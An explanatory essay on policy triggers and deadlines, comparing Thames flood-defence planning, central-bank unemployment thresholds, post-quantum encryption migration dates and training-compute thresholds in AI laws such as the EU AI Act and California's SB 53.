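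Most of the change seems to have come from new assumptions about the future. The Agency adopted the highest official projection, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and a higher starting level for ordinary spring tides. It also had a new model for predicting closures, which Brand and Haigh describe in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*. The model simulates many possible futures with different storm surges, river flows and forecasting accuracy. It includes tidal cycles that last several years, whose peaks add to the number of closures.

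The plan therefore combines the two approaches. The Agency uses thresholds to set the required heights of the walls, which stay fixed, and forecasts to set the dates by which the walls must reach them. In its reviews, it corrects the forecasts while there is still time to build, and changes only the dates.

The deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement moved for a different reason. The replacement must still be working by 2070, but the Agency now allows 30 years between the decision and that date instead of 20, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The planners had underestimated how long their own response would take, which monitoring the sea could not have revealed.

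The Agency maintains only 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 walls and embankments, so much of the response also depends on the landowners and other organisations that maintain the rest. Within most of London, an Act of 1879 lets the Agency carry out neglected maintenance and charge the owner. Elsewhere on the estuary it has no express power to force owners to act.

Keeping options open has proved useful. Early modelling led the planners to reject storing floodwater on marshes, and the 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. By 2023 the options had become closer in costs and benefits, and flood storage is now one of seven candidates, although it would need more reliable flood forecasts. But until the Agency chooses, it needs rights to land for all seven, in an area where land is in high demand.

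The 2070 date may not hold either. In August 2026 the IET, a professional body for engineers, relayed a Financial Times report in which officials said that the barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, says this is because the gates have been used more often than expected. With a lead time of 30 years, replacement in 2060 would require a decision in 2030, and replacement in 2050 would have required one in 2020. If the officials are right, the government must decide well before 2040 or find a way to build much faster.

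### Dynamic adaptive policy pathways

The Thames method spread quickly. Reeder and Ranger report that New York City's climate advisers recommended the same kind of flexible pathways and that Dutch researchers drew similar maps for their own water system.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) turned the approach into a general method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, which combined two lines of work. The first was the planning with signposts and triggers that Walker applied to airports. It grew partly out of assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list the assumptions their plan depends on and watch for signs that one is failing. The second was Dutch research on "adaptation tipping points", the conditions under which an existing policy stops meeting its goals.

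Planners first set their goals and list possible measures. They then find each measure's tipping point and use scenarios to estimate when conditions will reach it. Haasnoot and colleagues call that date the measure's "sell-by date". For example, a hypothetical higher dike works until the sea has risen 50 centimetres. Its sell-by date might be 2060 if the sea rises fast and 2090 if it rises slowly, but the tipping point is 50 centimetres in both cases.

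The planners then draw a map that looks like a metro map. Each line is a measure and ends at that measure's tipping point, and stations mark where planners can change to another measure. The map shows which early choices lead to a dead end. After picking a preferred route, the planners add signposts, triggers and back-up actions in case events don't go as expected. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies fresh water to much of the northern Netherlands.

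Unlike a simple threshold rule, a pathways map also shows what people can do once the first response is no longer enough, which matters for a danger that keeps growing. In the Thames plan, the Agency already expects London to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120, whichever option it picks by 2040.

The method works only if planners can find the tipping points. Reeder and Ranger admit that tipping points for the estuary's wildlife were hard to find, and they suggest assuming a threshold, testing it and revising it. London also had unusual advantages. Its existing protection was very good, so waiting was safe, and raising walls was an affordable way to gain time. A city with weak defences might have to commit to a large project before it had learned much.

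### Unemployment thresholds for interest rates

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England cut their interest rates nearly to zero and had little room to cut further. They turned to forward guidance, which means telling the public how long rates are likely to stay low. If investors believe it, long-term borrowing becomes cheaper at once.

The Federal Reserve first tied its guidance to dates. In August 2011 its rate-setting committee said that it expected to keep interest rates near zero until at least mid-2013, and it later moved the date to late 2014 and then to mid-2015. People found these changes hard to interpret because a later date could mean that the committee had become either gloomier about the economy or more willing to support it.

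On 12 December 2012 the committee replaced the date with conditions. It expected to keep rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 per cent, provided that it projected inflation of no more than 2.5 per cent one to two years ahead and that long-term inflation expectations stayed stable. The committee said these thresholds were consistent with its earlier date, so it had changed the form of the guidance more than how long it expected to keep rates near zero.

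The Bank of England followed on 7 August 2013, a month after Mark Carney became governor. It said it would not raise its interest rate from 0.5 per cent at least until unemployment, then 7.8 per cent, had fallen to 7 per cent. The guidance would lapse earlier if any of three "knockouts" occurred: a forecast of inflation at 2.5 per cent or more in 18 to 24 months, a loss of confidence that inflation would stay under control, or a threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means.

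The Bank's forecasts implied that unemployment would not fall to 7 per cent until the second half of 2016, about three years away. In January 2014, less than six months after the announcement, official figures put it at 7.1 per cent. On 12 February the Bank replaced the guidance. It said that the economy still had spare capacity to use up before rates rose, that any increases would be gradual, and that rates would probably settle below their pre-crisis level of 5 per cent. It set no new unemployment threshold.

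American unemployment also fell faster than forecast. In December 2012 most Federal Reserve officials expected it to be between 6.8 and 7.3 per cent at the end of 2014, but it was below 6. The committee said in December 2013 that it would probably keep rates near zero until unemployment was "well past" the 6.5 per cent threshold, and it dropped the threshold three months later.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England |
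|---|---|---|
| Threshold announced | 12 December 2012 | 7 August 2013 |
| Threshold | 6.5% | 7% |
| Unemployment at the time | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Threshold dropped | 19 March 2014 | 12 February 2014 |
| First reported figure below the threshold | 6.3% (April 2014) | 6.9% (December 2013 to February 2014) |
| First rate rise | 16 December 2015 | 2 November 2017 |
| Unemployment at the first rise | 5.0% | 4.3% |

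The Bank's first rate change after dropping the threshold was a cut to 0.25 per cent in August 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union. The rise in 2017 only took the rate back to 0.5 per cent.

### Why unemployment misled the central banks

Both central banks used unemployment as a proxy for spare capacity, meaning how much more the economy could produce before inflation picked up. When many people are looking for work, firms can expand without bidding up wages.

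The Bank of England's forecast was wrong because productivity stagnated. The Bank had expected that as demand recovered, firms would get more out of their existing staff and hire slowly. Instead, firms had to hire, and unemployment dropped. Yet wages grew slowly and many part-time workers still wanted more hours, which suggested that the economy had more room to grow than the unemployment rate implied. In the United States, unemployment fell partly because the official rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, and some had.

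The central banks also had to estimate the unemployment rate at which inflation would become a problem. Nobody can observe this rate directly, and their estimates kept falling. The Bank of England put it at 6 to 6.5 per cent in early 2014 and at 4.5 per cent in 2017. Both the indicator and the danger level in the lead-time formula moved.

The Thames planners had an easier task than the Bank of England on both counts. An engineer can measure the height of a wall, and water that rises above it floods the land behind. The sea level also changes little between reviews. At 3.6 millimetres a year, it rises less than 2 centimetres in five years, so a planner who has the rate wrong can usually correct it before the decision is due. British unemployment, by contrast, fell seven-eighths of the way to the Bank's threshold within six months of the guidance.

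Relying on unemployment, a bad proxy, would have done more damage if the Bank had been bound to raise rates at the threshold. The Thames thresholds are meant to ensure that building starts in time, while the central banks' thresholds only marked the earliest point at which they might raise rates. When unemployment fell to the threshold too soon, the banks could wait.

### Points for reconsideration

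That is also the main defence of the guidance. Both central banks said from the start that reaching the threshold wouldn't automatically raise rates. Ben Bernanke, then the Federal Reserve's chair, called the figures "thresholds, not triggers". If unemployment fell to 7 per cent, the Bank of England's committee would review the economy and decide what to do. On this view the policy worked, because the Bank kept rates low, reviewed the economy as unemployment approached 7 per cent, and concluded that it still needed support.

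I see no reason to doubt that this was the design, but this kind of threshold gives the public much less information than a trigger.

With its 7 per cent unemployment threshold, the Bank of England indicated when interest rates wouldn't rise but left open when they would. Many investors nevertheless treated 7 per cent as the signal for a rise, and expected one sooner as unemployment fell. The confusion continued after the Bank replaced the number with a description of spare capacity. In June 2014, after Carney had hinted at an earlier rise and then softened the message, the MP Pat McFadden compared the Bank to an "unreliable boyfriend".

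Studies of the effects are more favourable than that remark, though their findings differ on how much guidance achieved. *The Effects of Policy Guidance on Perceptions of the Fed's Reaction Function* (Femia, Friedman and Sack, 2013) used surveys of the firms that trade directly with the Federal Reserve. These firms took the guidance to mean that the Federal Reserve would support the economy for longer than they had expected. They drew that conclusion from the dates as well, so the threshold wasn't the only way to convey it.

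In *Forward guidance at the zero lower bound*, Filardo and Hofmann (2014) compared several central banks. They found that guidance made expectations of near-term interest rates less volatile, but had less consistent effects on the level of rates that investors expected. The effects of guidance are hard to isolate because central banks were also buying large quantities of bonds to lower borrowing costs.

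Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) compared dates with thresholds more directly in *Can more public information raise uncertainty?* They measured how strongly bond yields in several countries moved when economic news came out. Guidance generally made yields react less, as a central bank would hope, but guidance tied to a date in the near future made them react more.

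## Replacing vulnerable encryption by fixed dates

The Thames planners can wait for the sea to reach a set level before acting, because it does little damage until it tops the wall. Encrypted messages are at risk earlier, since an attacker can copy them now and read them years later, once a machine exists that can break the encryption. A threshold rule that took effect when somebody built that machine would protect later messages but not those already copied. Governments and companies have therefore mostly set dates for replacing vulnerable encryption, and encryption is the strongest case in technology policy for acting on a forecast.

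### Messages copied today

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line, a step called key establishment. Digital signatures, a related technique, let a computer check that a website or software update comes from the organisation named as its source. Both depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. The best-known system is RSA, often used with 2,048-bit keys (RSA-2048). A newer family of systems uses elliptic curves.

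In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve these problems. Nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography, the intended replacement, runs on ordinary computers and relies on different mathematical problems, which quantum computers have no known practical way to solve.

Security agencies call copying encrypted messages to read later "harvest now, decrypt later". The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing it, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The deadline for protecting a piece of data is therefore the date a quantum computer that can break the encryption arrives, minus the number of years the data must stay secret, as *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) explains. Diplomatic and medical records can need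 decades of secrecy, so the deadline for some of them has probably passed.

Replacing encryption is also slow. In the Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security*, the cryptographer Michele Mosca writes that an organisation can dismiss a corrupt insider or patch a software bug soon after finding it, but that cryptography underlies everything else and takes many years to replace.

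### Mosca's inequality

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems protecting long-term secrets must migrate well before the machine exists. The inequality that bears Mosca's name makes this exact. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. If

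x + y > z,

some data will be exposed.

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 7 years and the attack becomes possible in 12. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 17 years, which is 5 more than the time until the attack. Messages sent during the last five years of the migration, between years 2 and 7, are therefore exposed. For example, a message sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 17, but attackers can read it from year 12. A message sent next year is safe because it no longer needs to be secret by year 12.

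The result depends heavily on z, the number that people know least about.

| Years until the attack is possible | Latest safe start for migration | Messages exposed if migration starts now |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | In 3 years | None |
| 17 | Now | None |
| 12 | 5 years ago | Sent from 2 to 7 years from now |
| 8 | 9 years ago | Sent from 2 years ago to 7 years from now |
| 5 | 12 years ago | Sent from 5 years ago to 7 years from now |

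If the attack is 8 years away or less, people have already sent some of the exposed messages, and no migration can protect those. If it is 5 years away, there are also two years when attackers can read new messages immediately.

The calculation assumes that attackers copy everything and that migration protects nothing until it is complete. An organisation that moves its most sensitive systems first will do better than the table suggests.

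Signatures are different because an attacker gains nothing by copying them in advance. Forging a signature requires the machine, so x is zero and migration only has to finish before the attack becomes possible. With a seven-year migration and an attack in 12 years, an organisation could wait five years before starting. A threshold rule could work for signatures if people could foresee the machine seven years ahead.

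### When nobody knows the arrival date

Mosca's inequality treats z, the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, as a known number. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, describe the inequality as a special case of a rule based on the probability that such a computer will arrive in time to do harm. Under that rule, an organisation decides how large a chance of exposure it will tolerate and starts migrating when the chance exceeds that limit.

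Around 2015, Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some of the main public-key systems by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. An organisation that needed 7 years to migrate and 10 years of secrecy had to look 17 years ahead, to 2032, so its chance of exposure was more than half. An organisation with the same migration time that needed only 4 years of secrecy had to look ahead to 2026, so its chance was one in seven. If both tolerated a risk of 20 per cent, only the first needed to start migrating at once.

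The machine didn't arrive by 2026. That is what Mosca's forecast made most likely, and it says little about whether the odds were right.

Gupta and Rana also point out that a single fixed deadline gives too little protection to data that must stay secret for a long time. If the machine arrives in 2035, finishing migration in 2030 is early enough for data that must stay secret for five years. Medical records that must stay secret for 25 years needed protection from 2010.

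Experts can agree on the odds of a quantum computer breaking current encryption by a given date and still disagree about when to start replacing it. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison by Baradziej of four kinds of timing model, including Mosca's inequality and the real-options approach. The models led to different advice because they differed in how they represented the computer's arrival, how much they discounted future losses, and whether they counted an intercepted message as harm immediately or only when somebody reads it. The last difference matters most here because, if interception is already harm, each day of waiting adds harm, which reduces the usual value of waiting for better information.

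### The dated plans

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the encryption standards that federal agencies use and much of the world follows. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), proposed discouraging the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. Regenscheid (2026), also of NIST, presented the same dates in March 2026. That summer, NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the 2024 document as a draft.

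A presidential order has since superseded the draft for the most important federal systems. Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) gives agencies until the end of 2030 to use post-quantum key establishment on these systems and until the end of 2031 to use post-quantum signatures. It also starts work on a rule that would set a deadline of the end of 2030 for many government contractors. NIST must try the migration on some of its own systems by the end of 2027, which should show other agencies how long the work takes.

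The NSA separately oversees national security systems, which carry classified and military information. New commercial equipment for these systems must support post-quantum methods from 2027, and older equipment that can't run those methods must be retired by 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a slower plan in March 2025. Its announcement, *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*, gives organisations until 2028 to find their vulnerable systems and plan the work, until 2031 to complete the highest-priority upgrades, and until 2035 to finish everything else.

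| Organisation | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Discourage old methods after 2030, forbid them after 2035 | Proposed in a 2024 draft |
| White House | Key establishment by end of 2030, signatures by end of 2031 | Binding for the most important federal systems |
| NSA | New equipment from 2027, incapable old equipment out by 2030 | Required for national security systems |
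| NCSC | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Advisory |

Other governments have chosen different dates for the same threat. *UK post-quantum cryptography*, a comparison by the British trade association techUK, reports that Australia recommends finishing the migration by the end of 2030, while Japan aims to move its government agencies by 2035. The European Union wants high-risk uses in critical infrastructure to migrate by 2030 and medium-risk ones by 2035.

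### Falling hardware estimates

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, to break RSA-2048 in eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, cut the estimate to less than a million qubits with the same assumptions about the hardware, although the calculation would take up to a week.

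Lower estimates followed in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimated that fewer than 100,000 qubits would be needed, running for about a month. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the company Oratomic, based its figure on a machine that uses atoms as qubits. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 23,000 qubits of another type and just over three days.

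These estimates don't form a single downward trend, because the later ones assume different and often better hardware. Gidney saw no way to cut the 2025 estimate by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about the machine, and the 2026 papers changed them. Pappalardo and colleagues assume qubits that avoid one kind of error for about a century, far longer than anyone has measured. If the qubits avoid it for only an hour, the requirement roughly doubles to 45,000 qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper from Google, warns that a small machine with demanding specifications may be harder to build than a larger, simpler one. The best quantum processors had at most a few hundred qubits in March 2026.

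Even the fall in the estimate on unchanged assumptions would have made a simple threshold rule fail. Suppose that in 2019 a government had decided to start migrating when machines reached a tenth of the dangerous number of qubits. That trigger would have been 2 million qubits, more than twice the number that Gidney later thought sufficient for an attack, so the migration would have started after the danger had arrived. In the lead-time formula, the dangerous level H had fallen below the trigger T, and monitoring the machines would not have revealed this.

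The government could have updated the trigger with each new estimate, but only if researchers kept publishing them. The internet company Cloudflare (2026) quotes the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, who warned that people will at some point stop publishing such estimates to avoid helping attackers. Cloudflare thinks that point has passed. In March 2026 Google announced a much faster way to break elliptic-curve encryption and proved that it had the method without revealing it, and Oratomic deliberately left out crucial details of its own work.

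Some dates changed more than others. NIST proposed 2030 and 2035 when the leading estimate was still 20 million qubits, and it kept those dates after Gidney lowered that estimate. Gidney supported the dates even though he did not expect a sufficiently large machine by 2030. He wrote, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." A date chosen that way includes a safety margin, so it need not change whenever the forecast does.

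The technology companies reacted faster in 2026. In March, Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* set a target of 2029, citing progress in hardware, error correction and resource estimates. Two weeks later, Cloudflare brought its target forward to 2029. The June order then moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, as Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports, while Britain kept its dates. The order's text mentions no new estimate, so it is unclear whether the papers prompted the change.

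The companies also changed what they would fix first. In 2022, Cloudflare made post-quantum encryption available on all the websites it serves, because while a quantum computer that can break current encryption is far away, the main danger is that attackers will collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later. With such a computer perhaps only a few years away, Cloudflare and Google gave priority to digital signatures, since an attacker who can forge one can get into a system or send it a fake software update.

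Few of the people who set these dates can check the physics. Filippo Valsorda, a developer of cryptographic software, says he does not understand all of it and describes his job as assessing risk for users. For someone in that role, a warning from several specialists can justify an earlier date even if the warning turns out to be wrong.

### The disclosures of December 2026

All of these plans were about quantum computers. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced a different problem. AI companies had told them of discoveries that affected the security of some encryption already in use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately urged the operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration.

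The NSA asked them to list where they used vulnerable methods, require the new standards in purchases, and plan for replacing hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies now aim to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected, with critical systems done sooner.

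These weaknesses were separate from research Anthropic had published on 30 November about the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that the research described a theoretical quantum attack that would need more computing power than any realistic machine could supply. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

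The two AI companies cut a multiyear plan to about seven months because they saw evidence that the old encryption was weaker than people had thought. Their response resembled a threshold rule, except that neither company appears to have published the condition or the response beforehand.

The governments kept their schedules. The NSA called for more speed but, in the reported advice, did not replace its main dates, and its rule for new equipment was already due to take effect within 30 days. Britain's NCSC responded on 3 December by telling organisations to keep to its existing timetable and to focus on finishing the highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. It recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

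Britain and the United States gave different advice after the same disclosure. Their audiences partly differed, since the NSA is responsible for classified networks and the NCSC was also advising ordinary businesses. But neither had said in advance how strong the evidence of a new weakness would have to be before organisations should move faster, or how much faster they should move. A plan with fixed dates could specify both, for example by requiring organisations to replace the old encryption in critical systems within a year if a national security agency confirmed a serious weakness in it.

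Earlier preparation almost certainly helped, even though the planners had prepared for a different threat. NIST had already published new standards based on different mathematics, so the companies could install an existing replacement. If they had needed to invent and test one first, the first half of 2027 would have been too early. Many internet connections had also already switched to post-quantum encryption. Cloudflare said in April that it protected more than 65 per cent of the human traffic the company handled, and by 1 December the figure was 73 per cent, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

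It is harder to say how much the dates contributed to this. Cloudflare began preparing in 2019, long before the current government deadlines, and turned on the new encryption for its customers without waiting for an order. But it credits governments' early timelines with helping the whole industry move. The strongest evidence would come from comparing organisations that faced a deadline with similar ones that did not, but nobody seems to have done this.

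Luck was also part of why the fixed dates helped. The weaknesses were in the mathematics of the old methods, which organisations already planned to replace. If the weaknesses had been in the new standards, organisations that had met every deadline would have had to migrate again. Specialists therefore also recommend cryptographic agility, the ability to swap one method for another quickly, and hybrid systems that combine old and new methods so that an attacker has to break both.

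The companies still have to complete the migration they decided on. Cloudflare expects the migration of signatures to take years, because each system depends on suppliers and partners who must migrate too. The two AI companies may have simpler systems than a network that serves much of the internet, but the first half of 2027 is only a target. Even if they meet it, vulnerable messages that somebody has already copied will remain vulnerable.

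### The cost of being early

If a quantum computer able to break current encryption takes decades to arrive, fixed dates will have made organisations spend money and staff time long before they needed to. Cloudflare concedes this objection for signatures, saying that post-quantum signatures add "only effort" if the machine is far off.

Early deadlines are also harder to meet when they are set with little notice. Laurent Leloup of the Global Quantum Threat Alliance called the June order a "brutal acceleration" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. techUK notes that Australia's 2030 target could be especially demanding for organisations with long-lived equipment or many suppliers.

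The NSA replies that delay also costs money. Some devices have their signature checks built into the hardware, and an owner who buys one without post-quantum protection may later have to replace the whole device. The NCSC adds that many small and medium-sized businesses will get the new methods through routine upgrades from their suppliers. These businesses may therefore pay very little to move early.

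An invented example shows when this reply works. A government department uses devices that last ten years, replaces a tenth of them each year and can't upgrade the old ones. From the start of 2027 it buys only devices with post-quantum protection. If the deadline is the end of 2035, the only unprotected devices still in use will be those bought in 2026, so the department has to scrap a tenth of its stock early. If the deadline is the end of 2030, it has to scrap six-tenths, everything it bought from 2021 to 2026.

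So the objection is strong against a near deadline for replacing old equipment, but much weaker against an early rule for new purchases. A department that had started buying protected devices in 2021 could have met the 2030 deadline without scrapping anything, although it could not have bought them to NIST's standards, which were not yet finished. Protected devices are available from 2027, and every year of unprotected purchases adds the eventual cost of replacing another tenth of the stock.

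Planners still have to weigh the cost of scrapping old equipment against the secrets it carries. Replacing hardware by 2030 may be worthwhile for diplomatic messages but a waste of money for a door lock or a printer, so planners have good reason to set different dates for different systems.

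## Compute thresholds and other triggers in AI law

Governments could set dates for replacing encryption because they knew which methods organisations had to replace and roughly how long the work would take. Lawmakers who wanted stricter rules for the most powerful AI models had no such timetable, so most of them chose a training compute threshold. It would apply whenever a powerful model appeared, and a company could check before building a model whether it would meet the threshold.

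*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, explains the appeal of compute thresholds. Models tend to improve steadily with more computation, so compute gave a rough idea of a model's abilities before its training started. Outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, for example by asking the company that supplied the computing power. Computation is also expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

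Training compute can be calculated from the hardware used or from the size of the model and its training data, and each result can be checked against the other. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The total is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the resulting model has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 11.5 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives the same total. A large gap between the two figures would suggest a mistake or some undeclared training.

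### Four laws compared

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the US government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same threshold. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP.

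| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue test | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results | Commerce Secretary |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | European Commission, unless Parliament or member states object |
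| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | State legislature |

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds represents only about 17 months of growth in the largest training runs at recent rates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

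The revenue test measures what a company can afford and has little to do with its model's abilities. In California, a company whose model was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but whose revenue is below $500 million must publish some information about the model and report incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a safety framework (its plan for testing models and handling dangerous abilities). This saves small firms money, but a new company could raise billions from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and avoid the main duty because its revenue is still low.

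### How the European rule works

Article 51 of the EU AI Act uses compute as evidence of a model's capabilities, rather than treating it as dangerous in itself. The Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could do serious harm across the EU market. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities.

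Guidance from the European Commission tells developers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start a large training run. Once they know the model will pass the threshold, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. When they do, they can also argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. Citing good safeguards generally won't work, because safeguards reduce the risk from a model without making it less capable. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties end when the Commission tells a developer that it accepts the argument. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

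The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

The law, unlike California's, lets developers contest false alarms and lets the Commission correct misses. The first remedy will probably work better, because a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold has the evidence and a good reason to present it. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, its developer has no duty to notify anyone and a strong incentive not to, so the Commission or its scientists have to discover the problem themselves.

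The Commission treats every version that a company develops from the same large initial training run as a single model, whatever the company calls it. This prevents a developer from splitting its training into several small "models" that each stay below the limit. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, which usually means that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

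Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the EU AI Act. The European Commission acknowledges that this grace period may also cover a new release built on an old training run. A company could therefore release a much improved version in 2026 and not have to comply with these rules until August 2027.

### Forecasts of how many models will exceed the thresholds

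A regulator that uses a fixed threshold still has to predict how many models will cross it, because an office with staff to supervise 20 models can't supervise 200.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They expected between 45 and 148 to exceed 10²⁶, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

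Kumar and Manning started with the total computation the world would devote to AI. Past training runs suggested that it would grow 6.3-fold a year, while an analysis of chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, a choice they admit is subjective, and got a median of 4.1-fold. They then assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of the total to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. The rest would go to running models and research experiments.

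Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using records of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. Each tenfold size range received about 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as the range below it. Since each model in the higher range also needs ten times as much compute, the two ranges contain roughly the same number of models.

This pattern explains why the number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster each year. When the largest model's size rises from ten times the threshold to a hundred times, the models above the threshold span two tenfold size ranges instead of one, and developers release about twice as many of them each year.

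The same pattern makes the number of models captured by a relative threshold much more stable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

These figures may be higher or lower than the number of models that regulators must supervise. They may include models that the EU doesn't regulate, such as those that companies offer only in China, and it is unclear whether video generators count as general-purpose. But the records also leave out many less prominent models, and the forecast doesn't count models that other companies modify.

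Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and also predicted rapid growth. It started from spending on the largest training run, then estimated how many other models would be close to it in size. Its central estimate was about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 estimate ranged from 61, if investment stalled and few companies stayed at the frontier, to 528, if investment boomed and spread widely. A constant growth rate between the two central figures would give about 120 models at the start of 2029, within Kumar and Manning's range.

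These estimates are very uncertain, but even in the slow scenario, the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises about sixfold between 2027 and 2030. A regulator can therefore conclude that it will need either more staff or a higher threshold, without knowing which scenario is right.

### What the counts show so far

Nobody can properly check these forecasts yet, because the public counts are incomplete. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thinks fall below that level but can't rule out. The list was still online in November 2026, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. It omits Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere describes as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. So 33 is best read as a minimum for mid-2025, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's starting point of about 30 in April that year.

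Counts also differ because people define "model" differently. Epoch's list has separate entries for GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. If o1 was developed from the same initial training run as GPT-4o, the two would count as one model under the Commission's rule.

A bigger difficulty is that developers rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI rates only 9 of its 33 entries as high-precision and 10 as speculative. When it knows too little about a model's training, it often infers the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴. An outsider relying on that estimate would have wrongly placed the model above the European threshold.

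Developers can easily measure the compute they use, but the public has difficulty checking it. Article 52 of the EU AI Act would help, because it requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

### Why compute has become a weaker proxy

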